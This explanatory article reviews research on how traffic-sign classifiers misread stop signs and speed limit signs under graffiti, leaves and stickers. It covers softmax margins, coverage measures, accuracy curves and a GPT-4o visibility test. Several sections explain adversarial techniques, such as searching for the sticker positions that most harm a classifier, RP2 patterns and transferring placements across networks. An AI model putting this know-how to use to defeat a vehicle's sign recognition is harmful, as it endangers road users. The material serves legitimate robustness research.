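# Graffiti and Occlusion on Stop Signs: When Image Classifiers Misread Them

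## How does a classifier read a stop sign, and what counts as a misreading?

Traffic sign recognition is the task of finding road signs in camera images and identifying each one. Driver-assistance systems may use it to show the driver the current speed limit, and self-driving cars use it as one input to decisions about speed or braking. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the output as an interface between vision and the rules of the road, since the car identifies a sign to determine which rule applies.

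Over years outdoors, signs get covered by branches, stickers and paint. *Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning* (Dineley, Natalia and Sudirman, 2024) cites a field study of highway signs in which about 2.3% were damaged badly enough to need replacement. Recognition programs usually tolerate a modest amount of covering, but they fail when too much of the sign is hidden or when a smaller covering hides the wrong part. The amount they tolerate depends on the sign, the program, and whether someone chose the covering to mislead the program. The stop sign is one of the more tolerant signs, in large part because of its design.

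### The design of the sign

The octagonal outline, the red background and the word STOP each identify an American stop sign. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the national rulebook for signs, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) requires stop signs to be octagonal and reserves that shape for them alone. It also advises against mounting another sign on the back of a stop sign where the edges would stick out and obscure the outline. Most other signs share their shape with signs that carry different messages. Warning signs use the diamond, for example, and speed limit, parking and direction signs all use the rectangle.

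Other signs can share a stop sign's colours and wording. The "all way" plaque that hangs below some stop signs is also white on red, and the word "stop" appears on rectangular signs such as Stop Here on Red. But FHWA bars any secondary message from the face of a stop sign, so a clean one shows little besides the word and the border. In the State of Maryland's official drawing, titled *R1-1* after the sign's code, a sign 30 inches (76 cm) across has letters 10 inches high, a third of its height, inside a white border three-quarters of an inch wide.

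A person who knows that only stop signs are octagonal can identify one from its outline alone, even from behind. A neural network instead learns from labelled pictures whichever patterns separate one class from another. An experimenter has to test whether a given network relies on the outline, the colour or the letters, for instance by covering them.

### From photograph to answer

Recognition normally takes two steps, as *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) explains. A detector draws boxes around the parts of a scene that probably contain signs, then a classifier assigns each cropped image one class from a fixed list. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) describes a current system of this kind, in which the network YOLOv8s locates the sign and a small network, MobileNetV3-small, sorts the crop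 into one of 35 classes. YOLO networks can do both jobs in a single pass, but this system splits them because, according to the paper, the combined design often gives up accuracy for speed.

Much of the research on stickers and graffiti concerns only the classifier. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) followed what they call a standard crop-resize-then-classify pipeline. They did the cropping by hand, so their networks always started from a well-framed sign.

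Resizing can remove much of the detail in an image of a sign. A classifier takes a fixed number of pixels, and the number varies a lot between studies: 32 by 32 in *DARTS* (2018), both 32 by 32 and 128 by 128 in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), and 299 by 299 in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022). If a 76 cm stop sign fills a 32-pixel crop, each pixel covers about 2.4 cm of the sign. The letters are about 11 pixels high, and the white border is less than one pixel wide. A 7.6 by 25.4 cm bumper sticker shrinks to roughly 3 by 11 pixels, and a thin line from a marker pen may almost disappear. At 299 by 299, the same bumper sticker is about 30 by 100 pixels.

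The resized picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional network (CNN) slides a set of small filters across this grid. Each filter is a grid of weights, perhaps five pixels square. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the picture resembles the filter's pattern, such as a slanting edge between red and pale sky, so the sums form a map of where the pattern occurs. The next layer runs its own filters over the maps from the first, so it can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet at the corner of an octagon. Training sets the weights in the filters, adjusting them until the network's answers match the labels. The simpler of the two networks that Eykholt and colleagues built has three layers of filters. A final, fully connected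 layer computes a score for each class from all the maps.

The scores have no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns them into positive figures that add up to one. For a class *i* with score $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over every class on the list. Suppose a toy classifier has only three classes and gives a clean stop sign the scores 5 for Stop, 3 for Speed Limit 45 and 1 for Yield. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities come out at 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier picks the highest and answers Stop.

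The margin is the gap between the score for the right class and the score for the runner-up, here 5 − 3 = 2. If a sticker lowers the Stop score to 3.8 and raises the Speed Limit 45 score to 3.4, the probabilities become 0.578, 0.387 and 0.035. The classifier still answers Stop, but the margin has fallen from 2 to 0.4, which the answer alone doesn't show. A second disturbance with a little more than a quarter of the sticker's effect on the margin would change the answer.

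The difference between two scores equals the log of the ratio of their softmax probabilities, $z_1 - z_2 = \ln(p_1/p_2)$, so a reader can calculate margins from published results. Eykholt and colleagues reported the top two classes for every photograph. For one photograph of a stop sign with graffiti-like stickers, taken from 5 feet straight ahead, the network gave Stop 0.40 and Speed Limit 45 0.27, a margin of about 0.39. From 10 feet, it classified the same sign as Speed Limit 45, with 0.48 against 0.23 for Stop. That margin is about −0.74, which is negative because the network scored a wrong class above Stop.

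Researchers usually call the highest probability the classifier's confidence, which can be misleading. The probabilities for all the classes must add up to one, so they compare the classes with one another and don't measure how closely the picture resembles any sign. The highest probability can also be very high when the answer is wrong. For example, the second network in the same paper gave a stop sign with designed stickers a probability of 0.99 for Speed Limit 80.

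### The list of possible answers

Two image datasets recur in this research. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 51,839 images of 43 types of sign, including 39,209 for training, according to *DARTS*. LISA covers 47 types of United States sign, but some types have far more examples than others, so Eykholt and colleagues kept only the 17 with the most training examples. Their LISA classifier, LISA-CNN, reached 91% accuracy on its test images, and their GTSRB classifier, GTSRB-CNN, reached 95.7%. They had no German stop signs for their physical tests, so they replaced the stop signs in GTSRB with American ones. Their GTSRB results for stop signs are therefore about American signs.

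A classifier can only answer with a class on its list. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports networks trained only on German speed signs, in eight categories. Such a network would have to label a stop sign as some speed limit. *DARTS* exploits this limitation by altering images of logos and blank circular signs, which belong to no class, so that a classifier labels them as traffic signs. One remedy is to add a class for everything else. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for testing sign recognition against adversarial patches, has 11 sign classes and one background class. Some newer systems also interpret a sign's parts, its text and the surrounding scene, according to *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*.

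The list of classes also determines what a damaged sign can be mistaken for. Bayzidi and colleagues point out that no other class on the German list resembles an octagon with the word STOP, whereas the 30 km/h sign differs from the signs for 20 and 80 only in its first digit. A half-hidden 30 would be much easier to classify if the list included only one speed limit.

All of these are research networks, and nobody outside the industry can say how closely they match the networks used in cars on the road. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) calls commercial driver-assistance systems black boxes, meaning that outsiders do not know how they recognize signs.

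### Leaves, graffiti and designed stickers

Natural occlusion occurs when an object stands between the camera and the sign. Gimaletdinova and Akpaeva (2025), in *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, give tree branches and billboards as examples. These objects are usually some distance in front of the sign, so the part they hide changes as the car moves. A branch that covers the word from 40 metres away may not cover it from 15. Paint and stickers are on the sign itself, so they cover the same part of it as the car approaches.

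Ordinary graffiti is paint or stickers put up by people who weren't thinking about how a machine would read the sign. A designed sticker has a pattern computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The two can look very similar. Eykholt and colleagues published a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign next to one of their own designs, which they had made to resemble graffiti so that passers-by would ignore it.

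In an important intermediate case, the covering has an ordinary pattern but is placed to cause a misreading. Bayzidi and colleagues took realistic stickers of the sort that vandals use and had a search procedure decide where to put them.

### Kinds of failure

The simplest misreading is a wrong class, but even counting these requires a rule. Eykholt and colleagues counted a picture only if the network had correctly read a clean sign from the same distance and angle, so that ordinary mistakes would not inflate the apparent effect of the stickers. They also separated the targeted rate, the share of pictures classified as the particular wrong sign they were aiming for, from the untargeted rate, the share classified as anything except Stop. The untargeted rate is more relevant for a car that ought to stop, and it can be much higher. When they cropped the pictures in a partly random way, the network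 trained on German signs gave the intended wrong answer 60% of the time and some wrong answer 100% of the time.

Low confidence is a different outcome. The top class may be right but win by very little, or no class may score well. In the same paper, one altered right-turn sign scored 0.13 for Stop and 0.13 for Yield, which are nearly tied and too low to be a useful basis for braking. A system that discards readings below some cut-off would report no sign here, while a system without a cut-off would report Stop. Studies that publish only accuracy don't show this outcome, because they count a correct answer at 0.40 the same as one at 0.99.

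Lastly, the detector may never find the sign, which leaves the classifier with no crop to classify. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) treats this "disappearance" separately from misclassification and includes an example in which a YOLO detector misses the sign region entirely. Overall, it reports a fall in mean average precision from 0.82 to 0.23. That measure drops both when a detector misses a sign and when it mislabels one, so we cannot tell from the figure alone which happened. Detection on the road raises further problems, such as motion and distance.

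### Measuring the covering

Coverage is the percentage of the sign's surface that something hides or alters. A regular octagon that measures *d* between opposite sides has an area of $2(\sqrt{2}-1)d^2$, or about $0.828\,d^2$, so a stop sign 76 cm across has an area of about 4,785 square centimetres. The 193-square-centimetre bumper sticker from earlier covers about 4% of it.

Not all studies calculate coverage as the share of the sign's area that is hidden. Dineley and colleagues divide the area of the obstructing image by the area of the rectangle around the sign. Their method gives 3.3% for the bumper sticker, because the rectangle includes four corners that are not part of the sign. Bayzidi and colleagues divide the overlap between sticker and sign by the total area the two occupy, counting the overlap once. This still gives 4% for the bumper sticker if it lies wholly on the sign, but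 it gives a lower figure than the share hidden when the covering extends past the sign's edge. For example, if a clump of leaves as large as the sign hides half of it, the share hidden is 50%, but the method of Bayzidi and colleagues gives 33%.

*REAP* argues for stating a patch's real size instead of the percentage of the sign it covers, because signs differ so much in size. Even stop signs vary. FHWA prescribes a 30-inch sign for single-lane roads and lists an oversized 48-inch version, so the bumper sticker that covers 4% of the smaller sign would cover only 1.6% of the larger one. Centimetres are more useful for judging what a vandal could carry, but the percentage is more relevant to the classifier, because cropping and resizing remove information about the sign's actual size.

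The percentage of a sign that is hidden does not specify which part is hidden. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment that covered British signs in steps until only 10% remained visible, either from the bottom up or in randomly placed blocks. On a sign with the hours "8–20" near the top, covering from the bottom left the text visible until about 30% of the sign remained, while random blocks could hide it much earlier.

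How much graffiti a classifier can tolerate depends on the graffiti's placement and pattern, so there are at least three thresholds to measure. Each is the share of the sign that must be covered before accuracy falls below a stated level, such as 90%. The random-placement threshold applies when the covering can land anywhere on the sign. The chosen-placement threshold applies when plain covering is put where it does the most harm. The designed-pattern threshold applies when an adversary chooses both the spot and the pattern.

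Their order follows from the definitions. Write $A(c,p,t)$ for the accuracy with coverage $c$ at place $p$ and with pattern $t$, and let $t_0$ be plain covering. Then

$$\min_{p,t} A(c,p,t) \;\le\; \min_{p} A(c,p,t_0) \;\le\; \operatorname*{average}_{p} A(c,p,t_0)$$

because a minimum cannot exceed an average, and a wider choice of patterns, with plain covering still among them, cannot raise a minimum. So the designed-pattern threshold is never above the chosen-placement threshold, which in turn is never above the random-placement one. This concerns the most harmful covering possible. A particular designed sticker may well do less damage than a strip of tape in the right place.

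The thresholds can differ greatly. Bayzidi and colleagues found that random stickers, up to about 20% coverage, caused no significant loss of accuracy. When they used a search to choose the positions, stickers with an average coverage of 18% cut accuracy on a real 30 km/h sign from 97.85% to 0.71%. Those networks therefore tolerate 20% coverage only when the stickers are placed at random. The search tried only 100 random positions for each sticker and kept the worst. A more thorough search could find a worse position but not a better result for the classifier, so a chosen-placement threshold from this kind of experiment is an upper limit on the true one.

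## How does accuracy fall as more of a sign is covered?

When the covering is placed at random, a classifier's average accuracy falls gradually as more of the sign is covered. Accuracy falls more slowly for stronger networks, and more slowly still for those trained on partly hidden signs. For any single sign, however, the answer switches abruptly from right to wrong. Few experiments vary the amount of covering in a controlled way. The published curves are for speed limit signs, mixed sets of signs and cars, and there seems to be none for stop signs alone.

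### Speed limit signs

The most detailed measurements on signs come from Dineley and colleagues, who used photographs of German speed limit signs in 11 classes, ten for speeds from 20 to 130 km/h and one for the sign for no limit. For each photograph, a program picked one of ten pictures of obstructions, scaled it to the desired size, rotated it at random and pasted it somewhere inside the rectangle around the sign. The researchers made 2,260 test pictures for each of seven coverage bands, from 1–10% to 61–70%.

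They then took four networks pretrained on a large general image collection (AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet) and trained them further on either 845 ordinary photographs or 5,786 photographs with obstructions. In the highest coverage band, GoogLeNet was 17 points more accurate when trained on the obstructed photographs than on the ordinary ones. In the lowest band, training on obstructed photographs made GoogLeNet about 2 points less accurate, and AlexNet and VGG19 about 15 points less accurate. GoogLeNet already did better with this training at 11–20% coverage, while ResNet50 only began to do better with it at 41–50%.

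The two training sets differed in more than their obstructions. The second had almost seven times as many pictures and a different mix of classes, and the number of pictures of the 40 km/h sign rose from 15 to 910. Extra pictures alone probably don't explain the gain, because they should have helped in the lowest band too, where every network got worse. A more serious worry, which the researchers raise, is that a network might learn to recognise the obstructions. The same ten appear in training and testing, so the 17-point gain may overstate how much the training would help with a sign behind an unfamiliar branch.

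The bands also understate how much of a round sign is covered, because coverage here is a share of the rectangle. A square obstruction with half the rectangle's area fits exactly inside the circle, where it hides 64% of the sign. The same square hides about 56% of the sign when it sits in a corner of the rectangle.

None of the models exceeded 90% accuracy in any coverage band, even the lowest. Dineley and colleagues suspect that many signs in their dashboard pictures are too small, some only a few pixels wide. If we set the random-placement threshold at 90% accuracy, these networks fail it with almost nothing covered, and the obstructions aren't the cause. It is fairer to set the threshold at some fraction of each network's own accuracy on clean signs.

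### Real obstacles and pasted ones

Gimaletdinova and Akpaeva used real obstacles. Volunteers photographed fully visible and partly hidden signs in city streets, and the researchers worked with the 12 types of sign that had enough pictures. These include Give Way and Speed Limit 40 but not the stop sign.

Researchers trained YOLO11x, a recent YOLO network, on 11,000 pictures of fully visible signs. It scored 95% on visible signs and 64% on occluded ones, and it did worst when more than 50–60% of the sign was hidden. The researchers didn't sort the occluded pictures by coverage, so these two averages don't give the accuracy at each level of coverage. The two groups also consist of different photographs, so some of the 31-point gap could come from other differences, such as lighting.

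Two other networks trained on visible signs, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet, scored 56% and 52% on occluded ones. These low scores are more likely due to weak training than to occlusion, because both networks barely passed 50% in the paper's general tests when the researchers retrained only the last layer.

The researchers also trained models on pictures of visible signs with squares, stripes and other shapes pasted on. On real occluded signs, YOLO11x and the researchers' own small network then scored between 55% and 82%. The best score is well above the 64% from clean training, so pasted shapes can apparently help, but not reliably. When the training set included real occluded photographs, the small network reached 96% and VGG16 reached 99%, though apparently in tests that mixed visible and occluded signs. Pasted shapes therefore seem a poor substitute for real obstructions, which is another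 reason for caution about GoogLeNet's 17-point gain.

### The shape of the curve

The clearest published numbers come from pictures of cars. Gunasekaran and Jaiman (2023), in *Now You See Me*, trained networks to tell apart 177 car models, then hid 13%, 23% or 33% of each picture behind random coloured pixels. They first cropped every picture to the car so that the percentages would be roughly comparable. The table gives the percentage of cars that each network named correctly.

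| Network and training pictures | 0% hidden | 13% | 23% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, clean cars | 89.4 | 77.8 | 62.9 | 45.7 |
| VGG-19, clean cars | 84.0 | 60.7 | 43.5 | 28.1 |
| GoogLeNet, clean cars | 73.9 | 49.4 | 32.9 | 20.7 |
| ResNet-101, cars with 13% hidden | 89.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 70.6 |

Gunasekaran and Jaiman describe the decline as almost linear. This fits VGG-19, which loses between 1.5 and 1.8 points of accuracy for each point of coverage. As coverage increases, the rate of loss rises from 0.9 to 1.7 for ResNet-101 trained on clean images of cars and falls from 1.9 to 1.2 for GoogLeNet.

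If a network fails when its accuracy drops to 90% of its accuracy on clean pictures, linear interpolation between the measurements puts failure at about 5% coverage for VGG-19 and about 10% for ResNet-101. The ResNet-101 trained on partly hidden cars fails at about 22%, and it lost no accuracy on uncovered cars. Training with 33% hidden raised accuracy at 33% coverage only slightly further, to 72.9%, so training with some covering mattered more than training with the full amount. But these networks, too, were trained and tested on the same kind of patch.

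Signs probably tolerate more random covering than cars do. ResNet-101 lost 12 points of accuracy when 13% of the car was hidden, whereas Bayzidi and colleagues found no significant loss when random stickers covered up to about 20% of a sign. The car network had to distinguish 177 models, many of which differ only in small details.

### How cliffs average into a slope

For one picture and one growing patch, there is no slope. The margin shrinks until a wrong class overtakes the right one, and then the answer flips. Let $c_i$ be the coverage at which picture $i$ flips. If no picture flips back, the average accuracy at coverage $c$ is the share of pictures that flip later than $c$:

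$$A(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i > c]$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The curve is steep wherever many pictures flip at about the same coverage.

Suppose a classifier starts misreading the first of ten pictures when 5% of the sign is covered, the second at 10%, and so on up to 50%. The classification of each picture changes abruptly, but average accuracy falls in ten equal steps, and with thousands of pictures the steps would look like a smooth slope. If all ten changed at 25%, average accuracy would also drop abruptly there. A gradual decline in average accuracy is therefore no evidence that a classifier reads any particular sign a little worse with each added sticker.

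With nothing hidden, ResNet-101 gets about 11% of the cars wrong. It gets another 12% wrong by 13% coverage, 15% more by 23%, and 17% more by 33%, which leaves 46% still right. These are net figures, since the model can get a picture right again if a larger patch happens to land somewhere less harmful. GoogLeNet's accuracy falls steeply at first, probably because many of its right answers already had small margins, although the paper doesn't report margins.

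Averaging over positions can hide even larger differences. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) moved a black square covering about 8% of each GTSRB image through 36 positions. Their normally trained CNN had an error rate of about 3% with the square at the border and 50–59% with it over the centre. Of the 36 positions, 20 were at the border and four were over the centre. If the other 12 did as little harm as those at the border, the average error rate would be about 9%.

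Accuracy curves for random covering also give little guidance about designed patterns. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers covered about 19% of a Speed Limit 35 sign with two printed bars whose pattern was computed to mislead classifiers. They photographed the sign from four distances, and four ordinary networks got 6 of the 16 readings right. The sample is small, but random stickers did no significant harm at a similar coverage of 20%.

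A classifier would probably misread a stop sign only after more of it was covered than for a speed limit sign, because a small patch can hide a speed limit's digits but not a stop sign's outline, colour and word together. As coverage increases, accuracy on stop signs should therefore stay flat for longer than accuracy on speed limit signs, then fall more steeply. Running the procedure of Dineley and colleagues on the stop signs in GTSRB would test this.

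### Vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures, so it can describe a sign in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Beyond Accuracy* tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 30 British signs at seven levels of visibility. The researchers ran each picture three times in each of four setups, which ranged from a single request to a chain of three specialised steps, and collected 4,680 answers.

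GPT-4o also graded the answers. In one request, it scored each answer from 0 to 10 against a human-written description. In another, it judged strictly whether the answer meant the same as that description. The following shares of all answers at each level are calculated from the paper's counts of high-scoring answers.

| Sign covered | Scored above 7 | Scored above 7 and passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|
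| 0% | 60% | 47% |
| 20% | 44% | 30% |
| 30% | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 21% |
| 70% | 8% | 3% |
| 80% | 9% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 2% |

Average accuracy falls quickly at first, then more slowly, then fastest between 50% and 70% coverage. This may be because the average combines results from two kinds of covering. Random blocks caused most of their drop in accuracy at low coverage, while covering the sign from the bottom up lowered accuracy more gradually.

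These shares are not accuracy rates. Fewer than half the answers passed both tests even with nothing covered, partly because one of the tests was very strict. When the paper's first author checked 49 answers by hand, 17 that this test had rejected seemed acceptable, and it had not wrongly accepted any. The chain of specialised steps also lowered the averages, with a mean score of 3.4 compared with 5.3 for the best setup.

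High scores were less reliable for heavily covered signs. At 70% coverage or more, over half of the answers that scored above 7 failed the strict test, compared with 22–32% at lower coverage. GPT-4o could evidently give a plausible description of a mostly hidden sign, whether or not the description was correct.

GPT-4o is old for 2026, and the paper leaves GPT-5 to future work. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested newer open models on complex signs, such as direction and lane signs. The best model without extra training, InternVL3-78B, reached 68.0%. That result measures how well models understand complex signs, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would read partly covered signs better.

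### How often real signs are damaged

The 2.3% damage figure that Dineley and colleagues quote is an annual rate from *Field Investigation of Highway Sign Damage Rates and Inspector Accuracy*, for which Immaneni, Rasdorf and colleagues rode with night-time inspection crews in North Carolina in early 2005. The causes of damage included paintballs and gunshots as well as tree sap and scrapes from vehicles. Poor reflection at night was a more common reason for rejection than damage. Of the 197 rejected signs, 134 reflected poorly, 78 had human damage and 60 had natural damage, with some signs in more than one group. In *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) also flagged 68 of 462 signs in Missouri for poor reflection, which is a different problem from covering.

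*Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers* (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017) describes a 2012 survey in which a vehicle photographed more than 97,000 signs managed by the state of Utah and an operator reviewed the pictures. Almost 7% of the signs had some damage, including dirt, fading and bending. About 1.5% had been vandalised with stickers, paint, dents or gunshots. The vandalism rate was 1.7% for red signs (33 of 1,937) and 3.7% for yellow signs. Only 32 of the roughly 1,500 vandalised signs were stop or yield signs. The survey left out streets that the state doesn't manage, so it may not represent city graffiti well.

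Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019) gives a much higher figure, stating that vandals damage 1 in 10 Iowa signs each year. This includes signs that are knocked down or stolen, and a classifier can't misread a sign that has been stolen. A longer version from Iowa State University (2019) lists knocking signs down and stealing them as the two most common kinds of vandalism, ahead of gunshots at about 11%.

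None of these surveys reports how much of each sign's face was hidden, so the damage they recorded can't be placed on the accuracy curves. The North Carolina crews rejected signs for damage that obscured the message, which suggests fairly heavy covering. They were stricter with stop signs, and most crews would replace one for any noticeable mark if they had the supplies. Badly covered stop signs should therefore be rare there and not last long. Cars could eventually supply the missing measurements. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qualcomm system that estimates how occluded each sign is and whether it is readable.

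Because damaged signs are uncommon, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier handles them. Gimaletdinova and Akpaeva measured 95% accuracy on clean signs and 64% on partly hidden ones. If 1.5% of the signs on a road network were partly hidden, overall accuracy would be 94.5%, only half a point lower than on clean signs.

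## Does it matter which part of the sign is covered?

For most signs, the position of the covering matters more than the amount. Bayzidi and colleagues put ordinary stickers over about 18% of each of five kinds of German sign. When they used a search to choose the positions, classifier accuracy on the road fell almost to zero for four of the five. The stop sign was the exception, but later experiments on American signs and some of the group's own figures suggest that it isn't always so resistant.

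### Three ways to place a sticker

The group trained 11 networks on GTSRB, including two of the older VGG type and four sizes of ResNet, and tested them on the signs for 30 km/h, yield, no entry, children crossing and stop. Before pasting a sticker onto a photograph, a program matched the sticker's brightness and contrast to the photograph and added motion blur if the photograph was blurry. Otherwise, a crisp, bright sticker on a dim photograph might mislead a network for reasons unrelated to the part of the sign it hides.

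The researchers placed the stickers in three ways. In the first, they placed them at random, repeated each experiment 100 times, and checked that every part of the sign had been covered at least once.

The second used a saliency map, which shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The program centred a sticker on the highest point of the map, erased the map under the sticker and in a small margin around it, and centred the next sticker on the highest point that remained.

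The third was trial and error. For every sticker in the pool, the program tried 100 random positions and computed the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the right class a lower probability. It averaged the loss over the photographs:

$$L(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i + o),\, y_i\big)$$

$x_i + o$ is photograph $i$ with the set of stickers $o$ pasted on, $f$ is the network and $y_i$ is the correct label. The program kept the sticker and position that gave the highest average, then searched for the next sticker with that one still in place.

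Placing stickers by trial and error did the most harm on all five signs, and placing them at random did hardly any. The saliency method did less harm than trial and error even though it covered about as much of the signs, so the amount covered doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the saliency method uses derivatives, which describe the effect of slight changes to pixels, while a sticker replaces the pixels completely. The gap between the two methods was much wider for some networks than for others.

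Random stickers can look harmless even when a sign has a serious weak spot. Suppose that 1% of the possible positions are bad enough to change the answer. One random sticker has a 1% chance of landing in such a position, and five have about a 5% chance. In general, the chance of at least one hit in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

where $q$ is the share of bad positions. For 100 tries at 1%, that comes to 63%, and the search made 100 tries for every sticker in the pool. Average accuracy under random stickers would barely move, while the search would probably find the weak spot.

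This may also explain an apparent disagreement with *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), which rates the robustness of its traffic sign networks to generic stickers as very low. A test that fails a sign if a sticker in any allowed position changes the network's answer measures the effect of deliberately chosen placement, even if the stickers are ordinary.

### The road test

For the road test, the researchers put the stickers on real signs in the positions found by trial and error. They then drove towards each sign from 50 metres away, filming with a phone on the dashboard.

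They compared these stickers with patterns computed by RP2, the method Eykholt and colleagues used to design their stickers, and with the adversarial patch, a single eye-catching pattern meant to work anywhere in the picture. The table gives the average percent accuracy on the video frames.

| Covering | Share of sign covered | 30 km/h | Yield | No entry | Children crossing | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
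| None | 0 | 97.85 | 100 | 99.64 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary stickers, searched positions | 18.06 | 0.71 | 2.59 | 5.15 | 0.70 | 100 |
| RP2 | 19.9 | 29.22 | 67.12 | 71.95 | 1.13 | 100 |
| Adversarial patch | 23.96 | 100 | 99.37 | 100 | 99.37 | 100 |

The ordinary stickers did the most harm, although they covered the least of the sign. The adversarial patch covered the most but had almost no effect. Bayzidi and colleagues think this is because it left the important parts of the signs visible. They also think that RP2 succeeded partly because its stickers happened to hide those parts, and that its computed pattern contributed little. That is plausible, but to find out, they would have had to put plain stickers in exactly the RP2 positions.

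The perfect score for the stop sign rests on little evidence. The researchers couldn't feasibly test every combination on the road, so they hand-picked two networks for each sign, except children crossing, which got three. Successive video frames are also nearly identical, so a score of 100% represents far fewer independent tests than there are frames.

### Why the stop sign did better

Bayzidi and colleagues attribute the result to where the information is on each sign. On the 30 km/h sign, the searches for all the networks ended up covering the 3, which distinguishes it from other speed limits. The figures on the children crossing sign are also in the middle, and two or three stickers can hide them. The stop sign has a word across most of its face as well as a unique outline, and the searches for different networks didn't converge on any one part of it.

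This explanation combines the ideas that the stop sign's cues are spread out and that it has no lookalikes. A unique outline alone doesn't seem to be enough, because accuracy on the yield sign fell to 2.59% even though it is the only downward-pointing triangle on the German list.

Perhaps the networks make little use of outlines. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* examined this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to estimate how much each part of the image contributed. All the networks it tested relied strongly on the pictogram in the middle of the sign and only sometimes on the border. The paper concludes that the shape of the signs doesn't really help the networks.

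If the same is true of the networks in the road test, it would help explain the yield result. A German yield sign is blank in the middle, so a sticker there might look like the pictogram on one of the many triangular warning signs in the list. A stop sign has a word instead of a pictogram, and a sticker that hides one letter leaves the other three visible.

The outline may still matter in other circumstances. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks signs with patches along their edges, argues that disturbing an object's shape can substantially affect a classifier's decision. But its patches have computed patterns, so they do more than hide the edge.

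To separate the two ideas, researchers could add a class to the German list, a red octagon with a different word on it, then retrain the networks and repeat the sticker search. If accuracy on stop signs fell sharply, the lack of lookalikes had been protecting stop signs from misclassification. I expect some fall, since stickers over the letters would hide the only difference between the two classes.

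*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the two signs with a different kind of interference, a 30 cm infrared display placed in front of the sign at a position chosen from heatmaps. With the display 5 metres from the camera, most networks still read the stop sign correctly, but most misread the 30 km/h sign. At 10 metres and beyond, most networks misread the stop sign too. The display's position also mattered. When the researchers moved it to partly cover the letter S, one German-trained network no longer misread the stop sign at shorter and intermediate distances, and the display had a negligible effect on another.

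### Occlusion maps

Hiding parts of a sign one at a time shows more directly which parts a network needs to classify it correctly. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and ran the network again at each position. They mapped the probability of the correct class, which is low where the square interferes with classification. They also made a second map showing the most likely class at each position.

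One of their pictures contained a Pomeranian and a ball. The network answered "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a picture of a car, some lettering on the car produced the strongest response in the network's last layer of filters, but the probability of the right answer depended most on a wheel. The answer doesn't necessarily depend on text that strongly activates a filter, so it would be risky to assume that a network recognises a stop sign by the word on it.

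The same procedure can be applied to a whole set of test pictures. Saxena and colleagues in effect made an occlusion map averaged over many German signs, and their black squares did the most harm when placed over the centre.

One problem with occlusion maps is that they can be misleading if they show probability, which barely changes when a network is very confident. With only two classes, a margin of 8 corresponds to a probability of 0.9997 for the right class, and a margin of 4 to 0.982. The effect of a square that halves the margin would hardly show on such a map, so it is better to map the margin itself.

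Covering the sign with a single square can also fail to reveal redundant cues. Suppose the word and the red octagon each add 2 to a network's margin for Stop, and nothing else contributes. Hiding either one leaves a margin of 2, so the answer stays the same and both cues would look unimportant on a map of answers. Hiding both reduces the margin to zero.

This could also affect the sticker search by Bayzidi and colleagues, which placed one sticker at a time and never moved an earlier one. Such a search can miss a pair of positions that does harm only in combination. Small drops in confidence do change the loss, which gave the search some guidance, but it was probably least effective on a sign with several independent cues. Some of the stop sign's apparent strength may therefore come from the search method.

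Finally, the grey square hides part of the sign but also adds four edges and a colour of its own, and a network may respond to those. In an experiment with black and white stickers, described below, the wrong answer for a stop sign depended on the sticker's colour.

### Placements found on one network and tried on another

Someone who wants to mislead a car usually can't run a search on the car's own network. They could search on a network of their own and hope that the positions they find work on the car's network too. Bayzidi and colleagues tested this with simulated stickers. They tried the placements found for each of their 11 networks on all the others and averaged the results over the five signs.

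Average accuracy was about 22% on the network that the search had used and about 40% on the other ten. (Both figures are calculated from the paper's full table of results.) The placements were therefore less effective on the other networks, but those networks still gave more wrong answers than right ones overall.

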